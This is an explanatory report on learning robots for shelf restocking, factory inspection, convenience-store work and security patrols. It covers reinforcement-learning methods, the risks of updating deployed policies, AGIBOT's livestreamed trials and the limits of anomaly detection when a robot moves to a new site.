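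The team also added cameras on the wrists, reduced the control of each hand to "open" or "close", and smoothed the commands. A separate vision-language model marked the empty place on the shelf with a green box in the camera image. The team cut failed movements from the recordings but kept the recoveries that followed.

A policy trained on the same demonstrations without these measures failed all 50 test attempts. The policy trained with them placed the bag in 16 of 50 attempts (32%) and took about 24 seconds per bag. Because all the measures were added at once, we can't tell from this comparison which mattered most.

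A replica with one product also leaves out most of the visual clutter of a shop. For *HSC-VLA*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) collected 2,100 demonstrations with a two-armed robot at densely filled supermarket shelves. In dense clutter, a fully fine-tuned π0 succeeded in only 34.3% of attempts, while their own system, which blanks out irrelevant objects in the camera image, succeeded in 86.7%. Their system reached 66% on longer restocking tasks. Blanking out objects helps with clutter, but it could be dangerous near people, because if the vision model classed a customer's hand as irrelevant, the policy would receive an image without the hand.

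### Value functions and advantages

A policy trained only by imitation has no way to improve on its demonstrations. Sala Sisó and colleagues therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task, each attempt receives a score, and training favours the actions that led to better scores. They adapted RECAP, a method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence introduced in *π*0.6* (2025).

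In the chips task, every time step costs one point, and a failure costs another 80. The total from a given moment to the end of the attempt is called the return. A value function is a network that predicts the return, in this case from the camera images and the instruction. The advantage of an action is the difference between how things went and what the value function predicted. Over a stretch of N steps it is

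Âₜ = (Rₜ − Rₜ₊ₙ)/s + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here Rₜ is the return from time t, oₜ is the set of images at that time, V is the value function, and s is the average length of an attempt, which scales the values to between −1 and 0. The first term is a penalty for elapsed time, and the other two give the change in the value function's estimate. The team set N to 25, which is one second at the robot's control rate.

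Suppose an average attempt takes 1,000 steps, and the value is −0.50 when the hand is above the box. In a good attempt, the robot gets a firm grip within the next second and the value rises to −0.40. The advantage is −0.025 + 0.10 = 0.075. In a poor attempt, the bag slips and the value falls to −0.60, so the advantage is −0.025 − 0.10 = −0.125.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes one of several ways to use these numbers in training. The method multiplies each example's influence by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β controls how strongly training favours good actions. With β = 0.1, the weights are 2.12 for the firm grip and 0.29 for the slip, so the firm grip counts about 7.4 times as much. With β = 1, it counts only 1.2 times as much.

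RECAP uses a label instead of a weight. In the chips study, the words "Advantage=True" came before the instruction for the best 40% of time steps, and "Advantage=False" came before it for the others. Corrections by a human operator also got "True", whatever their calculated advantage, which Amin and colleagues note is reasonable only if people always correct the robot well. The policy trains on both labels, but in use the instruction always carries "Advantage=True".

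### When more practice made the robot worse

The first round of refinement raised the success rate from 32% to 42%, and the second lowered it to 22%. With 50 attempts per policy, the 95% confidence intervals are 21–46% for the original policy and 29–56% after the first round, so the gain may be due to chance. The evidence for the fall to 22% (interval 13–35%) is somewhat stronger.

Sala Sisó and colleagues attribute the drop to the changing mix of data. Over the two rounds they added 116 attempts by the robot, 75 of which had failed, and these attempts came to outweigh the demonstrations, which covered a wider range of good behaviour. To check this, they measured how far the network's internal representations of the robot's joint positions were from those for the demonstrations, and found that the refined policies had drifted away. They used this measure for diagnosis, not to stop the robot.

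The small amount of data may also have contributed. Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts per round for folding laundry and 960 for assembling boxes. Even with 960 attempts, their box-assembly robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, and improved only after the second.

Another possible cause is the scoring. If each time step is one of the robot's 25 control steps per second, the 80-point penalty for a failure equals only 3.2 seconds of extra work. An attempt that fails after 10 seconds would then lose 330 points, while a success after 24 seconds would lose 600, so the quick failure would score better. Amin and colleagues specify a large penalty so that failures always score low. The refined policies did become faster, taking 22.4 seconds per successful placement after the first round and 21.1 after the second. This explanation is a guess, because the team reports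 no runs with a larger penalty.

After each round of refinement, the robot also stopped after restocking one bag. Before refinement, it could restock up to four in a row. The value function gave its highest values to the end of a successful placement, so turning back to the trolley lowered the value, and training suppressed that movement. The success rate covered only single bags, so it rose in the first round even though the robot could no longer restock a box on its own. Operators now command the robot back to its starting pose.

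### One policy for 16 robots

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at AGIBOT, used 16 of the company's two-armed G1 robots, which are unrelated to Unitree's humanoid of the same name. One policy, built like π0.5, handled eight tasks. Four robots did the grocery tasks: filling a flat shelf, correcting misplaced items, restocking a freezer with a door, and restocking cartons in an open cooler. The other 12 made tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packed shoes. Each training run lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

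The model first learns to imitate 337 hours of demonstrations. A fixed copy of the resulting policy, written π_β, serves as a reference. Reinforcement learning then starts on 652 hours of stored data, which include the demonstrations, earlier attempts by robots, and recordings in which people deliberately explored what can go wrong. About a third of these data show failures. The robots start restocking shelves only after this stage, while a central computer continues training on old and new data in roughly equal parts.

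The reward is 1 if an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. A network called the critic estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect if the robot executes action chunk a in situation s. A second network, the value model, estimates how the critic's scores are spread over the actions recorded in that situation. The critic trains towards the target

y = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

Here r is the reward received during the chunk, s′ is the situation after it, and H is the chunk's length of 30 commands, or one second. The discount γ = 0.9999 makes a later success worth slightly less. Quantile_τ picks a score from the value model's range. At τ = 0.6, for example, 60% of the recorded actions score no higher than this. The critic's estimate is therefore based on the robot continuing with one of the better actions in the data, not an untried one. When the value model's predictions are uncertain, the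 algorithm lowers τ, which makes the estimate more cautious. Repeating this calculation passes credit for a success back, chunk by chunk, to the movements that made it possible.

The policy then moves towards the distribution

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The factor π_β keeps the resulting policy close to the imitation policy, and λ sets how much the critic's score, Q, counts. Suppose the imitation policy is equally likely to produce two chunks, with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.3. At the team's setting of λ = 2, the better chunk becomes e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely as the other. This weighting is the same kind as exp(A/β), because Q and the advantage A differ only by a constant in any one situation.

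Flow matching makes this harder because the policy takes several steps to produce a chunk. The critic can be used to find which small change to the finished action sequence would raise the chunk's score. A technique called adjoint matching converts that change into a training target for each step. While the robots are at work, training updates only the action head and leaves the vision-language backbone unchanged.

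### Human corrections and the gain over imitation

An operator can take over whenever an attempt seems to be going wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the correction like any other movement, so its credit depends on how the attempt ends. This is more careful than assuming that every correction is good, but it may distort the critic's estimates. If people regularly step in when a stack of cartons tilts, the critic learns to rate a tilting stack as likely to end well, which is true only while someone is there to help. The team doesn't report how often people intervened.

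The table shows the success rates for the grocery tasks. The last column shows the average score on the four long tasks, where a step that needed a second try earned half credit.

| Training | Flat shelf | Misplaced items | Freezer | Open cooler | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70% | 88% | 83% | 95% | 68% |
| Imitation with human corrections | 100% | 92% | 92% | 100% | 73% |
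| RECAP | 95% | 96% | 94% | 95% | 77% |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 100% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Learning While Deploying, after work | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 91% |

On the grocery tasks, the average rose from 84% with imitation alone to 99%, but the policy had already reached 97% with the stored data, before any learning on the job. The grocery results are therefore good evidence for training on failures as well as successes, but little evidence that learning on the job helps. The long tasks provide stronger evidence of that, because their average score rose by 12 points in the four hours.

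The team does not state how many attempts each figure is based on. *SOP* (2026), which describes AGIBOT's earlier system for the same grocery tasks, used 50 per task, but exactly 50 attempts cannot produce results such as 83% and 97%. A difference of two or three points could reflect a single attempt.

### The case for and against learning on the job

The main safety argument for training a policy while it works is that it learns from the situations it actually encounters. When a supplier changes a package or a manager moves a shelf, a fixed policy may repeat the same mistake all day, whereas a policy that keeps training soon has examples of the mistake to learn from. In one comparison in *SOP*, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of the robots' own attempts, with human corrections, raised it from 57.1% to 80%. A larger fleet also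 learns faster. Four robots took 72 minutes to reach 80%, and one robot took 174 minutes.

But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly model safety. A robot that bumps a customer's arm and then fills the shelf still earns the full reward. The method does discount later rewards, so at 30 commands a second, a success that comes a minute later is worth about 16% less. The robots became 24 seconds faster on the long tasks, which the team attributes to fewer hesitations and retries, though some hesitation may be worth keeping in an aisle with children.

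A robot's training objective can account for contact as well as task success. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method that trains the policy inside a network that predicts video of what would happen next, so the physical robot doesn't have to learn by hitting things. One part of the system evaluates success, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The protection depends on the accuracy of these predictions, and shelf work also requires the robot to touch some objects and avoid others.

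Continuous learning also makes test results a less reliable guide to the policy in use. In Wang and colleagues' system, the central computer sends out a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, and each robot loads it when its current attempt ends. During an eight-hour run, half of the updates arrived within 38 seconds and 99% within 55 seconds. The procedure does not test a new version before the robots load it. The 95% average across all eight tasks applies to the version the team evaluated, and after another hour of learning the robots would be running different weights.

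When robots share one policy, a useful correction at one freezer quickly reaches every other freezer, but so do the effects of a fault. A camera that has slipped on one robot, or a series of failures wrongly marked as successes, can affect all 16. In the chips study, Sala Sisó and colleagues retrained in separate rounds and tested the result each time, so they noticed the fall from 42% to 22%. A shop that installed every update automatically would have replaced the better policy with the worse one.

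The safeguards in both studies are limited. Wang and colleagues had operators who could take over, updated the policy only between attempts, used the fixed reference policy and the frozen backbone, and kept a steady share of old data in training. Most of these measures limit how quickly the policy can change, but only the operator can stop an arm that is about to hit someone. Sala Sisó and colleagues also had an operator ready to intervene and counted collisions as failures. Neither paper describes a safety function or a procedure for returning a working robot to an earlier version.

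### Testing each update

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests updates before adopting them. The system retrains π0.5 on successful parts of the robot's own attempts, then tries the new version for a limited number of attempts while keeping the old one as a fallback. It adopts the update only if the targeted skills improve and neither overall success nor previously adopted skills decline by more than a set margin.

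The system rejected 5 of 12 updates in simulation. Average success on ten tasks was 64.8% with a fixed policy, 65.8% with regular updates and no checks, and 73.8% with checks. The checked system also triggered its own training, so the checks don't account for the whole difference. On a physical robot, the team forced one update that the system had not triggered and used it without a check. Success fell from 40% to 20%, but with 20 attempts each, the difference is only four successes.

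Monitoring updates after release is not enough on its own. In a simulation in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a detector missed three of 12 harmful updates that were already in use. A test before release can keep a harmful update off the robots altogether, but in the same study such a test also rejected 22.5% of sound updates.

A shop chain could limit the damage further by updating a few robots first. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends supervised trials on a small part of the fleet while other robots keep running the old policy for comparison. The chain would need to separate the results by hardware type, because a better average can hide worse performance with one version of the gripper. Going back to the old policy prevents further mistakes but doesn't repair what the robot has already broken.

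An update can also invalidate checks on other parts of the system. For instance, a program that detects unusual movements may depend on how the old policy moved. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) therefore calls for testing the new policy together with its monitor and fallback. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a record of which checks apply to which versions, so that a change automatically marks the affected checks as out of date. Such a record would also help regulators decide when a changed model needs a new assessment.

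Even a careful test can miss a rare fault. Suppose an update makes the robot knock over a glass bottle once in 200 attempts. A test of 50 attempts would miss this 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots made 1,604 attempts in their eight-hour run. If all 16 had received the update, they would knock over about eight bottles in a run that long, compared with about one if only two had received it.

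## The same robot in a tablet factory and in a convenience store

In June 2026, AGIBOT, which made the robots in the 16-robot experiment, ran eight of its G2 robots on a tablet production line in Nanchang. On 2 and 3 November, it put six G2 robots into a Shanghai convenience store with real customers. It streamed both trials live. AGIBOT reported a success rate of 99.99% in the factory, but two of the six robots in the store failed the company's own assessment.

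Both trials used the G2, which has a torso and arms on a wheeled base. Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) considers this design a sensible compromise for a shop with a level floor. The robots probably ran different software in the two trials. ITHome's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”* reports that AGIBOT's convenience-store robots run GO-3 Preview, which the company released on 29 October. The difference in results may therefore be due to the software as well as the setting.

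### Six days on a tablet line

The Nanchang factory belongs to Longcheer Technology, which makes devices for other brands. The robots at the final inspection stations take tablets off a conveyor, place them in test fixtures with millimetre accuracy, and then sort the good ones from the defective ones.

In an April livestream, one robot did 2,283 tasks in eight hours. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports a perfect run, but Yi, in *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, gives a success rate above 99.5%, which would allow up to 11 failures. On its website, AGIBOT (2026) put the rate at "over 99%", but the version of the announcement it sent to the press has "over 99.9%". The company's figures may cover all 140 hours that the robots had worked by then, which would partly explain the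 disagreement. Even a perfect run of 2,283 tasks doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

For the June trial, AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate. That implies about six failures, or between four and nine if the company rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent. Most came in the first two days. etnet's *智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026) reports 23,384 tasks by the end of the second day with 99.97% success, which implies about seven failures. In the remaining four days, the robots did another 41,000 tasks with at most three failures.

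A "task" here is only part of the work on each tablet. The line produced 17,625 tablets over the six days, with an average of 3.7 tasks per tablet. If six failures affected six different tablets, the failure rate was about one tablet in 2,900.

One failure happened at around three in the afternoon on the first day, when a conveyor did not respond in time to a robot's signal to move a tablet along. The robot continued its programmed sequence and put the next tablet on top of the first. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, attributes the fault instead to communication with the test equipment, and adds that someone had to intervene manually. The robot reported the problem, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Ai Wen, a project director at AGIBOT, told reporters that the robot had made no mistake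 and that the problem was in connecting two industrial systems. That diagnosis may be correct, but a human worker would probably have noticed the first tablet and waited.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the trial as running around the clock and gives a 100% success rate for telling good tablets from defective ones. Zhang reports shifts from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over six days, which fits AGIBOT's total much better than round-the-clock operation. The 100% rate applies only to sorting, so it doesn't contradict the 99.99% figure.

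### How long the factory robots had to prepare

By June, AGIBOT had been working on this job for more than half a year. In November 2025 it tested reinforcement learning on a pilot line at Longcheer, where the company said robots learned new skills within tens of minutes (Payne, 2025, *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*). Robots started on a secondary production line in December and moved to the main line in March. Along the way, engineers from both companies fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that made robots collide and mismatched communication protocols that lost commands.

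AGIBOT also reports much shorter preparation times. The first station took four months in total, but practice in a simulated copy of the line cut on-site debugging to 36 hours. Later stations took one to two weeks each, and retraining for a new tablet model takes up to four hours. Experience therefore seems to carry over well between similar stations in one factory. A new kind of job is harder. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that algorithm engineers still have to train the robot for every new application.

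The 99.99% is therefore the success rate of a system that engineers had spent months repairing at one site. That is a fair way to achieve high reliability, and most factory equipment is made reliable the same way. But many of the 60 repairs involved this line's sensors and protocols and would be of little use in a shop.

### Twenty-four hours in a convenience store

The store trial ran from 10 a.m. on 2 November to 10 a.m. the next day. One robot greeted customers, one fetched goods, one made coffee, and one handled hot food and the till. The other two inspected and restocked the shelves and cleaned the tables. AGIBOT counted 1,730 tasks:

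| Task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 | 39.5% |
| Fetching or delivering goods | 369 | 21.3% |
| Inspecting or restocking shelves | 277 | 16.0% |
| Making coffee | 147 | 8.5% |
| Cleaning tables | 128 | 7.4% |
| Serving hot food | 126 | 7.3% |

Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) gives 167 portions of food, but the categories add up to 1,730 only if that number is 126.

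World Journal's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」* (2026) describes how invited testers deliberately made the work harder. They mixed ordinary cola with sugar-free cola and asked only for the sugar-free. They also jumbled the chewing gum for a robot to put back, and blocked an aisle by standing in it or leaving a cardboard box there. The robots identified the right products, tidied the shelf, and stopped in front of obstacles before finding a way round.

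The shop created other difficulties. The robot drops a soft cake if it grips too loosely and breaks it if it grips too tightly. If it hangs a bag of sweets on its hook at a slightly wrong angle, the bag catches on the product beside it. The robots could also get in one another's way, since restocking, cleaning and fetching all use the same aisles.

AGIBOT assessed the robots during the lunch rush, the evening rush, the night and the preparation for breakfast. It presented the results like a staff appraisal in which four "trainees" earned permanent jobs. The greeting robot passed with the best customer ratings, and the fetching robot passed because it kept working through a surge of orders and sudden cancellations. The coffee robot's drinks were popular, and the company found the hot-food robot steady enough. AGIBOT described these results without giving a numerical pass mark, so another company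 couldn't apply the same test to its own robots.

### The two robots that failed

The cleaning robot came across a full bin during the night. It left its planned route and drove out of the shop. AGIBOT concluded that the robot was not reliable enough and that its rules needed adjusting.

Press reports added details as the story spread. NDTV (2026) says the robot never returned to its position. Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026), which draws on earlier English-language coverage, says the bin blocked the robot's path. ITHome, the Chinese outlet to which that coverage traces the story, mentions neither detail and describes the bin only as full. If the bin blocked the path, the robot may have planned a detour that happened to lead through the door. If the bin was merely full, the robot may have had no instruction for that case, or it may have gone looking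 for somewhere to put the rubbish.

AGIBOT failed the shelf robot for showing too little initiative and not keeping up with the pace of the shop. Qubit reports that it did not register how quickly goods were selling and left gaps unfilled. Cotidianul's *Doi roboți au picat testul angajării în China* reports instead that it could not tell products apart. A robot that can't recognise products needs better vision or more training images, while one that recognises them but doesn't act needs a better way of deciding when to start.

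### Why the shop is harder

On the tablet line, the robot starts work when the conveyor brings it a tablet. In a shop, it gets no such cue when the crisps are running low, so it has to check the shelf, judge how fast the product sells and choose restocking over other tasks. A policy can be very good at putting bags on a shelf and still do this badly. The restocking studies did not test this ability, because their success rates covered only what happened after someone had given the robot a job.

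Factory engineers can also prepare for the few things that usually go wrong. When the conveyor failed to respond in June, the robot had a second station to go to. Far more can go wrong in a shop, and customers create new problems all day by moving stock, leaving bags in the aisle or filling a bin. Testers can rehearse some of these problems, such as a blocked aisle, but not all of them. The full bin does not appear among their planned tests, which did include the cola and the cardboard box.

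The consequences differ too. A stacked tablet delays a factory by two minutes and may scratch a screen, although Li points out that one malfunction can disrupt a line with dozens of workers. A shop's doors open for anyone, so a robot can drive out among pedestrians and possibly traffic, where nobody has tested it. Nobody reported an injury in Shanghai, but leaving the shop was still the more dangerous error. A safety function that stops the wheels at the doorway would have kept the robot inside.

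### What the two totals leave out

The factory robots averaged about 127 tasks per robot per hour, compared with 12 for the shop robots. These rates are based on 512 robot-hours in the factory (eight robots for 64 hours) and 144 in the shop (six robots for 24 hours). Chip.pl, which calculated the shop rate, warns against using it as a measure of performance because the robots' actual working time and the difficulty of their tasks are unknown. Shop robots also have to wait for customers, particularly at night.

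The tasks have little in common. Greeting a customer and making a coffee each count as one task, and inspecting a shelf is in the same category as filling it. Excluding the 683 greetings and customer services leaves 1,047 tasks, which still range from wiping a table to picking out a particular bottle of cola.

A more serious problem is that the store total counts completed tasks but not attempts, so it can't yield a success rate, and it doesn't fall when a robot does nothing. The cleaning robot cleaned no tables while it was out of the shop, but this added no failed attempts. The shelf robot's main fault was failing to start tasks. The factory figures have a milder form of this weakness, because a robot's success rate doesn't fall while it is standing still. In April, AGIBOT reported that it lost less than 4% of production to downtime, which could be up to 5.6 hours out of 140.

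Neither total shows how much human help the robots had. Zhang describes one manual intervention in June but gives no count for the whole six days. For the store, Qubit points out that AGIBOT published neither how many people prepared the robots nor how much maintenance cost. The robots shared a coordinating system called Genie Master, which assigned jobs, could pass a job from one robot to another and stored corrected movements as training data. If a person supplied some of those corrections during the shift, people did part of the work counted in the 1,730.

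Neither count records near misses, so a robot that stops a centimetre from a customer is treated the same as one that stops a metre away. In the factory, some of the 60 earlier problems involved collisions between robots, but the 99.99% figure excludes them because they happened before the livestream began.

Four days before the store trial, AGIBOT (2026) proposed a measure of its own that would deal with some of these gaps. It calls the measure Worken:

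Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency

Output efficiency compares acceptable work with a benchmark, such as what a person would get done. In June, Ai Wen said the factory robots were 80% to 90% as efficient as a worker. If all eight had worked without help for 64 hours, the result would be between 410 and 461 effective hours. The ratio is uncertain because Yi reported in April that one robot matched two human workstations. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the store, because the autonomous hours and the efficiency are both unpublished. Like the reward in the 16-robot experiment, Worken has no term for harm.

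### Changing the shop to suit the robot

A company can build a shop that is easier for a robot to work in, instead of training the robot to handle an ordinary one. The light panels and fixtures in the Siemens cell also simplified the robot's work, on a small scale.

Galbot, another Chinese robot maker, has gone furthest in this direction. *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) describes the company's capsule-shaped shop in Shanghai, which covers nine square metres and has one robot and no human staff. When a customer asks for a cola, the robot takes it from the shelf and puts it on the counter. Customers have no reason to walk among the shelves or handle the stock, so most products stay in their expected places. The design also removes most situations in which the robot's arm could hit someone.

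Galbot had tried a similar arrangement at a trade fair in 2024, with a model pharmacy where visitors ordered on a tablet and the robot lifted medicine boxes with a suction cup. Galbot's product director, Zhu Hui, said in People's Daily Online's *大数据大模型助力 人形机器人学会“听话” 无人值守药店将成现实* (2024) that a foreign company had spent over a year and nearly 20 million dollars recording real robot data, but the success rate still dropped sharply in any new space. Galbot tried to reduce this problem by training more broadly, mainly on simulated data with about a billion simulated grasps, and by limiting what the robot had to handle in the shop.

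A standard shop design could also make safety evidence easier to reuse. In September 2026, Galbot introduced three shops in Hong Kong where, according to The Standard, the robots work without remote human control. If the company builds every shop to the same plan, a test of the shelves and the robot's arm in one shop is good evidence of how they will perform in the next, but weaker evidence of how the robot will handle customers, who may order in Cantonese or lean over the counter.

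FamilyMart, a Japanese convenience chain, will use robots in its ordinary shops but give them a simpler job. From January 2027, they will move bottled drinks from refrigerated storage to the display cases, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots*. Sensors track the stock, and a separate program calculates how many bottles to add from sales trends, so the robot doesn't need the initiative that AGIBOT's shelf robot lacked. It handles only bottled drinks, and it can stand a fallen bottle up again. FamilyMart expects restocking to take about 70% less time.

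A skill learned for such a narrow job may not extend to the products on the next shelf. Telexistence, which has more than 300 robots with Japanese convenience chains, is trying to build one system for many products. Its supplier AWS stresses in a blog post that teaching a robot to grab a rice ball has little in common with teaching it to bag a bottle of tea.

Simplifying a robot's work doesn't guarantee that the robot will be profitable. On 3 July 2026, the Chinese retailer Hongqi Chain announced plans to stop developing a robotic sales system for unstaffed shops, which it had begun in 2025. According to Yicai's *红旗连锁：拟终止机器人无人售货系统研发* (2026), the project had achieved some practical results, but the system was not ready for large-scale commercial use. Hongqi also cited its overall strategy, the return on its investment and the priority of other projects, but did not mention accidents. It will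 instead expand its 24-hour "cloud attendance" service, which keeps shops open under remote supervision.

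## Security patrol robots trained on a single site

In August 2026, LG CNS, the IT services company of South Korea's LG group, agreed to bring four-legged security robots to Tower Palace, a luxury apartment complex in southern Seoul. The robots will patrol the shared areas and underground car parks on their own and alert the management office to problems such as a suspicious person or an overheating electric car. Unlike the robots at Siemens or in the Shanghai store, they will not handle goods. They will mainly raise alarms, and whether an alarm is right depends heavily on what usually happens in that building.

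### The plan for Tower Palace

LG CNS will train the robots on data from Seoul's Tower Palace complex, including its layout, patrol routes, falls and fires, according to The Korea Times' *LG CNS to deploy security robots at Seoul's Tower Palace*. Service is due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, after about two months of technical verification. Managers will be able to speak and listen through the robots before deciding what to do.

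Han (2026) reports in *LG CNS, 피지컬 AI 상용화 속도…타워팰리스에 경비로봇 도입* that LG CNS wants its training platform to cut the time it takes to get a robot working at a new site from several months to one or two. Its partner, Tower PMC, manages about 100 high-end complexes. If the two companies extended the service to all of them and spent two months verifying each in turn, the work would take almost 17 years. They would have a strong incentive to shorten the checks and rely on the results from Tower Palace.

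By early December, no launch announcement or verification results had appeared. LG CNS held its quarterly earnings call on 30 October, when the two months should have been over. According to Kim's account of the call, *LG CNS "로봇 실증, 실제 수주로…구독형 사업 확대"* (2026), the company was still discussing commercial patrol services with customers. Newspim's *LG CNS, "피지컬웍스로 LG전자 로봇 학습"* reports that the company already runs patrol robots at an apartment complex in Busan, but neither account mentions Tower Palace.

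Two months is long enough to measure false alarms but too short to measure missed events. Suppose a complex has one real incident every ten nights. The robot would encounter six in 60 nights, and even if it detected all six, its true detection rate could be as low as 61% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). False alarms are easier to count because the robot has thousands of chances to raise one every ordinary night.

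Staged events can fill part of the gap. Dong-Ilbo's *창덕궁 누비는 AI ‘순라봇’… 화재-침입 사각지대 없앤다* (2026) describes a test during a patrol robot's trial at Changdeok Palace in Seoul. An employee held a butane torch close to the robot, which sounded a warning and alerted the control room. This is good evidence that the robot detects an open flame nearby, but weak evidence that it would detect a cable smouldering behind a parked car.

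### What engineers adapt on a patrol robot

Navigation is the part of a patrol robot most closely tied to its building. On the four-legged inspection robot in *Harness Robotic OS* (2026), one program locates the robot on a stored map, and another continually adjusts its path around obstacles. Engineers can move such a system to a new building by making a new map and route, without retraining a neural network.

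Recognition works separately. The robot takes pictures in all directions at fixed points, and the system sends selected images to Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, which flags possible problems. The software checks the format of each answer, and people review the report before sending anyone to deal with a problem.

A patrol robot may also need a model of what is normal at its site. *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (2023) describes one way to build it. The robot stores ordinary images with the locations where it took them, then compares new images with the stored ones on later patrols. If a new image differs too much, an operator reviews it, and the system adds it to the store if the operator considers it normal. The store improves with use, but the effects of careless decisions also accumulate. For example, if an operator dismisses an alert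 about a blocked fire exit, the system will treat the blocked exit as normal on later patrols.

At Siemens, fine-tuning changed how the arms moved, and people could see within a minute whether an attempt had failed. Training a patrol robot for a site may change what triggers an alarm without changing how the robot moves. Nobody can record hundreds of real fires as demonstrations. If the robot walks past someone who has collapsed, its own records may contain no sign of the failure.

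*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) found that adding even a few abnormal images to the training data significantly improved anomaly detection on a patrolling robot. This supports LG CNS's plan to train on falls and fires, though staged falls, like the staged mistakes at Siemens, may differ from real ones.

Most of these systems do not appear to use a general-purpose robot model. Harness Robotic OS doesn't, because its model, Qwen3-VL, interprets images but does not compute movements. People pilot the robot dogs of Undaunted, a security company in Atlanta. LG CNS has not disclosed which model the Tower Palace robots will use. It hosted a forum on robot foundation models in autumn 2026, but The Korea Times' *LG CNS brings global robotics experts together to advance physical AI* (2026) does not link those models to the patrol robots.

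Neubility, a Korean company with a robot at Deoksu Palace in Seoul, makes the most explicit claim about transfer between sites. iNews24's *'덕수궁 순찰부터 도쿄 배달까지'* (2026) describes Neubility's strategy of building a "spatial robot foundation model" that takes account of a site's layout, traffic and access rules, so that abilities proven at one site can quickly be used at another. The chief executive cites the company's new sites as examples, but the company gives no figures. Much of a robot's success at a second site may come from engineers adapting it there.

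### When "normal" changes

According to Segye Ilbo's *전하, 순라봇이 순찰 중이옵니다*, the patrol robot at Deoksu Palace watches for fires and collapsed visitors by day, and for fires and intruders at night after visitors leave. It must therefore treat a person walking through the courtyard as normal during the day but as a reason for an alarm at night. Engineers can program that rule because the palace has opening hours, but it would not work at an apartment complex, where residents come home at any time.

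Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured how a detector performs when its examples of normal images come from somewhere else. The study used four collections of surveillance video and four existing image-recognition networks. Each network turned normal images from one collection into lists of numbers. The detector then scored each new image by how much it differed from the five most similar normal images.

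The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.704 when the normal images and the test images came from the same collection, and 0.499 when they came from different ones. The network with the best same-collection results had the largest drop. Results also depended on the direction of the move. A detector built on images from one quiet walkway scored 0.384 on a busier campus, while one built on images from the campus scored 0.589 on the walkway. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate ordinary scenes at the new site as more abnormal than the real anomalies.

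Rashidi deliberately used a simple detector, so a better one might lose less. But *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in more general models. Three detectors that rely on the broad knowledge of pretrained models had scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on videos of crimes and accidents from many places, but they scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on video of a single street, where the anomalies included jaywalking and illegal parking. Two methods that had learned what was normal on that street reached a still modest 0.67. A fourth general detector classed every image of the street as normal, although its training had included all the anomalous test videos.

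The two video collections differ in difficulty, which probably explains some of the drop. Still, Mumcu and colleagues identify a real limit on general knowledge. Cars may be allowed to park in one part of a street but not another, and a fight is normal in a boxing ring but not in the audience. A general model can recognize a parked car without knowing where a particular building allows parking.

Some test results should carry over to a new site better than others. An electric car on fire is an emergency in every car park, so a good heat-detection result at Tower Palace is useful at the next complex. A good result for detecting "suspicious people" is much less useful, because it depends on who lives there and when deliveries arrive. A robot may also need less retraining if the new building is similar to the old one. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation* describes an early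 experiment in which a robot that had learned one corridor found little new in a second, similar corridor. It found much more that was new after training in a large open space instead.

### One real alarm in 220

Even a small rise in false alarms matters because real incidents are so rare. Suppose a robot checks 20,000 scenes in ten nights and one contains a real incident. The robot detects 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal scenes. The probability that a given alarm is real is

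P(real | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of scenes with an incident (1 in 20,000), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. On average, the robot raises about 200 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 220 is real. Suppose the company then moves the robot to a site where it raises false alarms in 3% of normal scenes. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that a person needs two minutes to check an alarm.

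| | Original site (1% false alarms) | New site (3% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ten nights | 200 | 600 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 220 | about 1 in 670 |
| Checking time per night | 40 minutes | 2 hours |

The robot is still right about 97% of normal scenes at the new site, which means it raises a false alarm in about one of every 33. For half of its alarms to be real, it could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 22,000 normal scenes.

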